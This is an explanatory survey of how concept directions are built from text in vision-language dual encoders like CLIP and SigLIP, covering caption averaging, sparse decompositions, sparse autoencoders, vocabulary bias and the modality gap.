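# Concept Directions from Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings as a Way to Specify Image-Based Behaviour

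## What is a concept direction, and why look for one in image-caption models?

A concept direction is a vector in the numerical space where a neural network represents images. It stands for something a person could name in a picture, such as wheels, stripes or an indoor setting. Researchers first obtained these vectors by collecting example pictures of each concept. Models trained on captioned images, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, make this less work. They map text and pictures to vectors in the same space, so a written description can replace the examples.

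Suppose an engineer wants an image classifier to call a picture a truck because of its wheels. The classifier's input is a grid of pixels, which at 224 by 224 in three colours comes to about 150,000 numbers. Nobody can write down a condition on those numbers that amounts to "has wheels", because a wheel can appear anywhere, at any size and angle, in shadow or half hidden, and each change alters thousands of values. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, identify this as a main obstacle to writing formal specifications (requirements precise enough for a machine to check) for vision networks. They want to specify that whenever the model predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. This requires a number for how strongly wheels are present, which a concept direction supplies.

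### Embeddings, and why a concept might be a direction

An image classifier usually has two parts. The encoder turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding, which is often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The classifier head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. For an image $x$, the scores are $f(x) = f_{head}(f_{enc}(x))$. Any information the head uses to tell trucks from cats must be in the embedding, so the embedding is a better place than the pixels to look for a concept such as wheels.

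The standard way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. If $v$ is the direction for "wheels", the strength of that concept in an image $x$ is $\cos(f_{enc}(x), v)$. For example, in a two-dimensional toy space, let the direction for wheels be $(1,0)$ and the direction for ears be $(0,1)$. An image with embedding $(4,3)$ then has strength 0.8 for wheels and 0.6 for ears, so it satisfies the truck rule.

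All this presupposes that some such $v$ exists. The assumption that it does goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, connect its prominence to a 2013 finding about word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". For images, a strict version goes as follows. Take pairs of images $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one concept only, say a clean kitchen and the same kitchen dirty. The concept is a direction if a single vector $v$ satisfies

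$$f_{enc}(x') - f_{enc}(x) = \alpha v$$

for every pair, where the number $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair.

Networks do not represent every concept as a direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim that networks represent some concepts as directions is so loose that Lee and colleagues doubt it counts as a hypothesis until someone specifies the model, layer, concept and test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the idea as a family of hypotheses.

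In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this fairly directly for vision, using 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, such as clean to dirty, young to old and two to three. They sorted the images into visually unrelated kinds, which for "two to three" were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. Real photographs rarely come in perfect pairs, so they paired images by closeness of embedding, which is only an approximation. Within one kind of image, the change had a consistent direction, above chance, in 99.1% of tests. When they tried the direction from one kind on another, the figure fell to an average of 52.2%, ranging from 99.3% for dog to horse down to 18.3% for dry to wet.

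CLIP did better than most here. Its two-to-three direction transferred better than chance between all four kinds of image, while in an encoder trained on class labels, 8 of the 12 transfers were no better than chance. But CLIP's cosine similarities across kinds were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind. So CLIP has a direction for "three" only in a weak sense, and it will probably work better on some kinds of picture than on others.

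There is also a theoretical reason to expect concept directions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what an encoder's embeddings must look like for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. They proved that, for concepts with two values and under idealised training, each embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the embedding in perpendicular directions. Real encoders partly fit this description. On a scale where 1 means that such sums reproduce the embeddings exactly, models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

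### Directions from example pictures

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for finding a concept direction. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects images of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the numbers each image produces at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these numbers to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the embedding space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to it that points towards the striped side. Some of the paper's experiments needed only about 30 pictures from a search engine.

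This training method always produces a vector, even when the example pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the classifier's output was consistent across runs. Repetition does not correct for bias in the example pictures of the concept. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

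The larger problem is that every new concept needs its own collection of pictures. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues call gathering these an expensive step that scales poorly with the number of concepts. They use RIVAL10, a ten-class image dataset with 28 annotated attributes. Without those annotations, an analyst who wanted a CAV for each attribute would have to assemble 28 sets of examples before testing any rules.

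### How CLIP puts sentences and pictures in one space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder ends in a linear map to a space of the same dimension, and CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The researchers trained both encoders together, from scratch, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

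Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N = 32{,}768$. The model computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch, which gives $N^2$ numbers, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers the rest. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $w_i$ for that of its caption, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa\, u_i\cdot w_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa\, u_i\cdot w_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\kappa\, u_i\cdot w_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa\, u_j\cdot w_i}}\right]$$

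The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch; the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The factor $\kappa$ scales up the cosines, which only range from -1 to 1, too narrow a range to give one caption among 32,768 a high probability. The model learns $\kappa$ along with its other parameters, starting from about 14 and with a maximum of 100.

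Radford and colleagues chose matching because it is an easier task than writing the caption. Their first model, which predicted the caption's exact words, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, the standard photo-classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occurred regardless of order. Training the simpler model on matching instead made learning another four times more efficient.

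The trained model can classify images for which it has had no labelled examples, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. For each class one writes a caption, such as "A photo of a truck.", and embeds it. The predicted class is the one whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \cos\big(g_{img}(x),\, g_{txt}(t_c)\big)$$

Here $g_{img}$ and $g_{txt}$ are the image and text encoders, and $t_c$ is the caption for class $c$. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images.

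In this procedure, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier, as Radford and colleagues note. A concept activation vector (CAV) is also the weight vector of a linear classifier. Kim and colleagues fit CAVs to pictures, whereas CLIP computes its weights from a sentence in a single pass through the text encoder. The sentence need not be a class name. Mangal and colleagues write captions about wheels or ears, and average the embeddings of several captions for each concept. They add that using directions is less risky in CLIP than in other models, because CLIP's training objective aligns each image with its caption by cosine similarity. Image and text embeddings nonetheless settle in separate regions of the space.

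A sentence can also specify a concept less ambiguously than examples can. A handful of truck photographs may all show wheels, metal, a road and daylight, so they leave open which of these the analyst meant, whereas the word "wheels" makes it clear.

Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier needs to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses the same embeddings but specifies each class with a sentence. The median over their datasets was 5.4, and the range was from less than one to 184. On most datasets, a linear classifier trained on all the labelled images beat the zero-shot one by 10 to 25 percentage points, so the embedding space contained better directions than those the sentences gave. Zero-shot CLIP was especially weak at counting objects, recognising tumours in tissue images and judging the distance to the nearest car.

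### The successors of CLIP

Models built on this plan are called dual encoders, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which extends one of them to video and sound, describes their style of training as the dominant way to learn transferable visual representations. The one it extends is SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, released from Google DeepMind. The SigLIP models replace CLIP's competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every image and text in the batch $B$: do these two belong together? *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives the loss as

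$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, v_i\cdot t_j + b)\big)$$

where $v_i$ and $t_j$ are the image and text embeddings, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and -1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\tau$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset. At the same model size and image resolution, SigLIP 2 scores 78.2% on zero-shot ImageNet where CLIP scores 68.3%, and its largest version reaches 85.0%. It had far more data as well as a different loss (10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages), so the gain does not belong to the loss alone.

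Meta's counterpart is Perception Encoder, which Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on images and then on video. In April 2026 Google DeepMind followed with TIPSv2, which Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed to align text with individual patches of an image as well as with the whole. Researchers studying concept directions have been slow to adopt these models, and much of their work still uses CLIP.

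### What "without manual labels" means

An analyst can take concept vectors from a text encoder with little work and no labelled data, as Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. But the link between the word "wheels" and pictures of wheels still depends on human descriptions. People described hundreds of millions of pictures on the web, often in alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it.

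The directions therefore depend on what people chose to write. Radford and colleagues considered using an existing collection of 100 million photographs, but many of its titles were camera filenames, and only about 15 million photographs had a title or description in English prose. For their own dataset, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms, mostly common words and phrases from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per term. They suspect that uneven coverage explains much of CLIP's uneven performance. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of a linear classifier on ResNet-50 embeddings for car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 points lower for flower species and aircraft types.

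Newer dual encoders learn partly from machine-written captions, though people still influence those captions indirectly. Cao and colleagues combine web alt-text with captions from two of Google's generative models, PaliGemma and Gemini. Bolya and colleagues generated captions for 22 million videos with a model they had improved using human-corrected captions of 265,000 other videos.

### Dual encoders and generative models

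The systems that most people now know as "AI that can see" are generative vision-language models, which are language models that take images as input and write text. One can ask such a model whether a picture shows wheels and read the answer. A dual encoder instead returns one vector for each image and one for each text, and one can only compare these vectors.

The two types are easy to confuse, partly because papers call both "VLMs". Mangal and colleagues use the term for CLIP, while Tschannen and colleagues use it for models that join an image encoder to a large language model. A generative model also often contains the image half of a dual encoder. Meta's Perception Language Model, for example, joins Perception Encoder to the language model Llama.

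Generative models also have internal directions, but they have no text encoder whose output can be compared directly with an image. The nearest equivalent is the table of vectors that the language model uses to choose its next word, which *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) says could serve as a ready-made dictionary of labelled directions. Applying these vectors directly to image embeddings gives poor results, so the paper's method first finds a linear map for each prompt to make the two comparable.

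With a dual encoder, by contrast, one sentence is enough to specify a direction, and people have used such directions in three ways. One is to check a rule, such as whether every image that a classifier labels a truck scores higher for wheels than for ears. Another is to reward an agent that learns from images, by scoring each camera frame by its similarity to a sentence describing the goal. The third is to edit a representation. Canizales and colleagues, for instance, erase a concept from an image's embedding and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

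## How is a direction built from words?

The usual recipe has four steps: write several captions that mention the concept, encode each one with the text encoder $g_{txt}$, average the resulting vectors, and rescale the average to length 1. For captions $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the concept direction is

$$v = \frac{m}{\|m\|}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{txt}(t_i)$$

Moayeri and colleagues, for example, built a direction for "red food" by putting the phrase into the caption templates that Radford and colleagues had used for ImageNet, such as "a photo of {}", and averaging over the templates.

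Averaging helps because the embedding of a caption reflects all of its words. Suppose three captions about wheels have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, -0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first coordinate stands for wheels, and the other two hold whatever each wording adds. Each vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the wheels axis. In their average, (0.8, 0, 0.2), the 0.6 and -0.6 cancel and the remaining 0.6 shrinks to a third of its size. Rescaling the average to length 1 gives about (0.97, 0, 0.24), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the wheels axis.

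Averaging captions cancels only the parts that vary between them. If every caption begins with "a photo of", that phrase's contribution stays in the average. It adds about the same amount to the scores of two concepts built from the same templates, so it has little effect on a comparison between them, but it does affect the raw score of a single concept. To isolate a context such as "in a tree", Moayeri and colleagues suggest either a neutral caption ("a photo of an object in a tree") or an average over captions that place each class of the dataset in a tree. In that average, the animals and objects largely cancel and the tree remains.

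### Subtracting one caption from another

Subtracting one caption's embedding from another's removes what the captions share. If "a clean kitchen" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "a dirty kitchen" has (0.8, 0, 0.6), then dirty minus clean is (0, -0.6, 0.6). The 0.8 for the kitchen cancels out. This is like comparing photographs of the same kitchen before and after cleaning, but with text.

A difference of captions also turns a comparison into a single direction. If $w$ and $e$ are the unit vectors for wheels and ears, then for any image embedding $x$

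$$\cos(x,w) - \cos(x,e) = \frac{x\cdot(w-e)}{\|x\|}$$

so an image satisfies the truck rule exactly when its embedding has a positive dot product with $w-e$. But the result is a contrast, and it can't tell an image with both features from an image with neither.

Subtraction also requires a second caption, and often there is no natural choice. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, point out that "tiger", unlike "day", has no opposite. They also found that antonyms are not each other's negatives in CLIP's embedding space. "Dirty minus clean" is therefore a different direction from "dirty", and an analyst has to decide which one the rule should use.

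### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

Sometimes the aim is to separate one whole kind of information from another, such as what an object is from how it looks. For example, when given an artist's name, image generators that take CLIP embeddings as input sometimes produce a portrait of the artist and sometimes a picture in the artist's style, because the embedding mixes subject and style.

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, used grammar to pull them apart, on the assumption that nouns mostly describe objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance. They took 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs from the dictionary database WordNet, leaving out any word that belongs to more than one class. With the embeddings of each class as the columns of a matrix $X_j$, the noun subspace is the set of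 $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of $W$, that solves

$$\max_{W^\top W = I}\;(1-\lambda)\,\|W^\top X_{noun}\|_F^2 \;-\; \lambda\sum_{j\neq noun}\|W^\top X_j\|_F^2$$

The first term is large when nouns keep most of their length after projection onto the subspace, and the second term subtracts the length that other words keep. The solution is the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $(1-\lambda)X_{noun}X_{noun}^\top - \lambda\sum_{j\neq noun} X_jX_j^\top$, so it needs no iterative training. Because CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, the researchers first flattened the sphere around its mean and fitted the subspace there. This step raised ImageNet accuracy from 39.4% to 57.8%.

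Projecting images onto the noun subspace before classifying them improved zero-shot accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, though usually by little (from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet). This is weaker evidence for a clean split than it looks, because the projection removed only 12 of the 512 dimensions, and the largest gain, from 37.8% to 44.7%, was on facial expressions, which one would not expect nouns to capture well. Splitting words by part of speech also can't separate two meanings that share one, such as the bird and the machine called "crane".

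### Writing an image as a short list of words

Cosine similarity scores each word independently of the others. For a photograph of a poodle, "poodle", "dog", "puppy" and "pet" will all score well, and the list of high-scoring words may be long. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, instead chooses the words together, looking for a few whose directions, added with positive weights, come close to the image's embedding.

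Let $C$ be a matrix whose columns are the directions of all the words in a vocabulary, $z$ the embedding of an image, and $w$ the list of weights, one per word. Ideally one would find the weights with the fewest non-zero entries that still reach a given cosine similarity with $z$. That problem is hard to solve directly, so SpLiCE uses a standard substitute:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

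The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that 5 to 20 words remain. Beforehand, they subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words, since the two occupy different regions of the space. They rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" describes nothing. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the words matched human captions less well.

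The method assumes that embeddings are additive. To check this, the researchers pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank one and fitted the embedding of the result as a weighted sum of the two originals' embeddings. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average, and the cosine similarity of the fit was about 0.76. For pairs of captions joined end to end, it was 0.88. Addition is therefore a fair approximation, at least for images or captions placed side by side.

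Some of the word lists are informative. SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies it returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly images in the validation set contain purple flowers. On photographs of celebrities, classification from the word lists alone was 97% accurate for gender and 88% for glasses, compared with 98% and 91% for CLIP. Yet the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this gap to non-semantic noise in the embeddings, but it could equally include visual information that no short phrase in the vocabulary expresses.

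A newer comparison, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable to SpLiCE. It used SpLiCE's default settings and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had used a vision transformer. SpLiCE scored 30.0% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 53.0%, and 7.0% on bird species, compared with 47.4% (each figure is a harmonic mean over two groups of classes). The bird result fits a weakness that Bhalla and colleagues had noticed, which is that one or two common words can't identify a red-breasted merganser.

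EZPC, a method proposed by Ozdemir and colleagues, starts from the word directions and then adjusts them. It fills a matrix $A$ with the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, then trains $A$ to stay close to those embeddings while keeping the resulting class predictions close to CLIP's. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favours matching CLIP's predictions. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, $\lambda = 0.01$ kept the directions near their phrases and gave 37.7% accuracy on the classes used in training. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy rose to 69.9%, close to CLIP's 70.6%. With $\lambda = 100$, it equalled CLIP's, but some of the concepts listed for an image were unrelated to it. If training moves a direction away from its phrase, the phrase may no longer describe that direction accurately.

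### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

All of these methods start with words, so they can only find concepts that someone thought to list. Another approach is to first find directions that the model uses and then search for text that matches them.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder. The transformer version of the encoder cuts the image into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, units that gather information from different patches. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of contributions from individual heads, and each contribution is a vector in the space that images share with text. Most of the direct effect on the embedding comes from the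 last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in the model the paper studies most closely.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, takes one head, its outputs on many images, and a pool of candidate descriptions. It picks the description along whose direction $r$ the outputs vary most. It then removes that direction from every output $c$,

$$c \leftarrow c - \frac{c\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Some heads turned out to specialise. The top descriptions for one were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while others collected colours, places or numbers of people. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else in the encoder with its average, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

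TextSpan returns a list of descriptions, but a reader still has to identify their common theme, such as shapes. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a score for how well a head's descriptions agree with one assigned label. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) identifies TextSpan as a light modification of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that approximates many signals at once with the same few building blocks. TextSpan is therefore closely related to SpLiCE, which solves a similar problem for one image at a time.

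Heads are units that the network's designers chose, and many concepts may share one head. A sparse autoencoder learns its own units. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained one on CLIP embeddings with

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\hat a - a\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1$$

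Here $z$ has many more entries than $a$, but the penalty on $z$ keeps most of them at zero. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction $p$ in CLIP's space, which it adds to the reconstruction. To name a feature, Rao and colleagues embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words and chose the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to $p$.

They then showed people the images that activated each feature most. The features were more coherent than CLIP's individual neurons, and the names were more accurate the closer $p$ lay to its word. Features far from any word often had no discernible theme. On a dataset of scenes with labelled attributes, the named features overlapped with the human labels somewhat less than a direct search with CLIP did (18.3% compared with 22.0%). The autoencoder is therefore useful for finding concepts that nobody listed, but it may not help with a concept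 one can already name.

Later work has made the naming step look less reliable. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same naming method and found 140 valid concepts in one of its models. According to *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), most features of autoencoders trained on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 respond almost only to images or almost only to text. If a feature never responds to text, its nearest word is a guess based on geometry, and one can't check that guess by giving the model the word.

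*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building sparsity into CLIP's own training. It expands the embedding to 55,296 dimensions and sets negative values to zero, which leaves fewer than 1% of the dimensions active for a typical input. Images and text activate the same features, so a feature can be named by running a vocabulary through the text encoder and finding the words that activate it most. This gave features for "dog", "cat" and David Beckham. A feature for Britishness responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, but the words it responded to were mostly city names. The sparse model's average zero-shot accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained as a baseline, but it was slightly worse at matching images to full captions. The names apply only to the new model, so interpreting an existing CLIP still requires an autoencoder.

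Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the autoencoder a moderate number of features. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Autoencoders with more features matched human labels better on ordinary images, but their features tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed. The researchers also warn that "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, so that no single feature represents it. There is also no agreed measure of success. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another or with a test in which a language model predicts a feature's activity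 from its description.

### Who chooses the words

All of these methods need a list of words or captions. An analyst with a particular rule in mind can write the list by hand or borrow one, as Moayeri and colleagues did with the attributes that RIVAL10's annotators labelled. Larger vocabularies come from word counts or a language model.

| Work | Vocabulary | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases | Most frequent in the captions of LAION-400M, a public image-text dataset |
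| Rao and colleagues | 20,000 words | Most frequent in English |
| Qin and colleagues | 98,619 words | WordNet and frequent English words |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 3,498 sentences | ChatGPT |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | 4,751 phrases for ImageNet | GPT-3, prompted with the class names |

The choice of vocabulary matters a good deal. Rao and colleagues had two features that were both named "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature received the correct name. When they instead removed "bridge", the features were named "Prague" and "Lisbon", after cities with a well-known bridge of the corresponding type, and someone reading only those names would have concluded that CLIP had learned features for the two cities.

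Evidence is mixed on whether language models are a good source of words. Bhalla and colleagues got worse accuracy and worse reconstructions when they replaced their caption words with a list from a language model. Gandelsman and colleagues got better results with sentences from ChatGPT than with common English words. But they had asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds found in their first results, such as colours, so their list was partly fitted to the model under study. A list that GPT-3 generates from class names has a different bias, because it contains what a language model associates with a class, whether or not CLIP can recognise it.

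### Captions that score well without describing anything

To write a caption that picks out pictures of a flower species, a person would describe its petals and colour. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) tested whether dual encoders place such captions closest to the pictures. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mistral-7B, to write descriptions of a class. The reward was the average cosine similarity between a description and images of the class, minus a penalty that kept the text readable by limiting drift from the original language model. They did this for seven dual encoders on six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. Their analysis covers the 33 of 42 combinations in which the new descriptions worked better for classifying images than the 80 generic templates of Radford and colleagues.

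ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions, agreeing with the researchers' judgement 86% to 88% of the time. For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions contained no information about the flower, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. Of the rest, 64% gave only non-visual facts, such as where the plant comes from, so about a fifth of all the descriptions covered what the flower looks like. With SigLIP, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative on five of the six datasets, and its descriptions of chihuahuas became anecdotes about the writer's pet. Birds were an exception for CLIP, with 84% of the descriptions informative and 64% of those visual.

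CLIP's ranking of the classes improved, which would not have happened if the reward had only favoured phrases typical of web captions that bring descriptions closer to all images alike. On flowers, CLIP's accuracy was 63.3% with the generic templates and 72.2% with only the uninformative descriptions. With informative descriptions, it was 73.5% for those containing non-visual facts and 66.9% for those containing visual facts. Because every description contains the class name, the experiment shows what helps when added to a name, not that CLIP recognises flowers by their habitat.

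A caption for "wheels" may pick out the right images because of what the word tends to appear with on the web, so its accuracy is poor evidence that its direction represents wheels as a visible feature. Tuning captions for accuracy can make this problem worse.

Small changes of wording usually have small effects. Adding "Click to enlarge." to the prompt "A photo of a [dog breed]" raised SigLIP's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.2% and lowered CLIP's from 58.5% to 58.3%. Changing the whole set of descriptions has a larger effect, and a set tuned to one model doesn't carry over well to another. CLIP classified flowers with 73.7% accuracy using the descriptions tuned to it, but 69.8% using those tuned to ALIGN, a similar model from Google.

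## Does a direction taken from text mean the same thing among images?

The recipes so far compute a vector from words and then compare it with pictures. CLIP's training makes the two only partly comparable. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. They named this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions, each of length 1, the distance was 0.82.

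A toy space with three coordinates shows what this does to a concept direction. The first coordinate separates dogs from cats, the second holds what all texts have in common, and the third holds what all images have in common. The dog image is at (0.3, 0, 0.9) and the cat image at (-0.3, 0, 0.9), while the word "dog" is at (0.3, 0.9, 0) and "cat" at (-0.3, 0.9, 0). The dog image then has a cosine of 0.1 with the word "dog" but 0.8 with the cat image.

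Classification still works, because the dog image's cosine is 0.1 with "dog" and -0.1 with "cat". Errors arise when someone reads the 0.1 as a sign that the dog is barely present, or applies a cut-off taken from image-to-image comparisons.

One simple remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts each modality's average from its vectors. SpLiCE also does this. Here the averages are (0, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0.9, 0), so the image and text vectors for "dog" both become (0.3, 0, 0), and those for "cat" both become (-0.3, 0, 0). The dog image now has a cosine of 1 with "dog" and -1 with "cat". The other remedy is to subtract one text vector from another. "Dog" minus "cat" is (0.6, 0, 0), so the offset cancels without centring. The truck rule benefits from this because it compares two text vectors. The cancellation is exact only if both text vectors contain the same amount of the offset.

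### Why the two regions form

Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, even for the same data, so a dual encoder's image and text embeddings start out apart.

Liang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by training small CLIP models from two initializations. From an ordinary random initialization, the gap between image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other run, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which left a gap of 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75. The contrastive loss can therefore open a gap even when training starts with almost none.

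Whether CLIP's loss keeps the image and text regions apart depends on the temperature $\tau$, which is the inverse of the loss's scale factor $\kappa$ and ends up at 0.01. When Liang and colleagues moved the two regions towards each other, the loss rose at this temperature but fell at higher ones. In a simulation with six image-text pairs, the loss no longer rose once they removed the mismatched pairs, in which an image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own.

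Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why low temperatures and mismatches work together. Suppose there are only two captions, and an image has a cosine of 0.5 with its own and 0.6 with the wrong one. At $\tau = 0.01$, the loss for the image is about 10. If the encoders bring the two similarities to within 0.01 of each other, the loss drops to about 1.3, although the wrong caption still ranks first. Making an image's similarities to all captions nearly equal means packing the captions into a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

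They tested this with two encoders that had the same architecture and starting weights, trained on pairs of altered copies of handwritten digits, so there was only one modality and no initial gap. The encoders still ended up 0.75 apart at $\tau = 0.01$, but only 0.07 apart at $\tau = 0.09$.

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the mismatches as well. They moved one image encoder's embeddings on top of another's, then trained the two encoders on pairs of identical photographs. When the training loss reached zero, a linear classifier could identify which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy, up from 50% at the start. They therefore prefer the name "contrastive gap". But the two encoders' average embeddings were only 0.06 apart, so the gap was very narrow. Mismatched pairs may explain why CLIP's gap is wide.

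More training would close the gap very slowly. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fall in CLIP's temperature during training reduces the loss before the two regions have moved together. It also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, the gap at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ would still be a quarter of its size at $t = 1{,}000$.

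Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) proved in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that, with unlimited data and encoders that can produce any arrangement, the contrastive loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption. The gap goes to zero even if images and texts start in separate cones. It remains only if they collapse into different flat subspaces, and then it equals the smallest angle that those subspaces can make. CLIP's embeddings do leave some dimensions unused, as this account requires. The proof seems to contradict the findings above, but it describes the lowest point of the loss, whereas the experiments describe where training actually stops. The theorems also assume the collapse, so its cause is still unknown.

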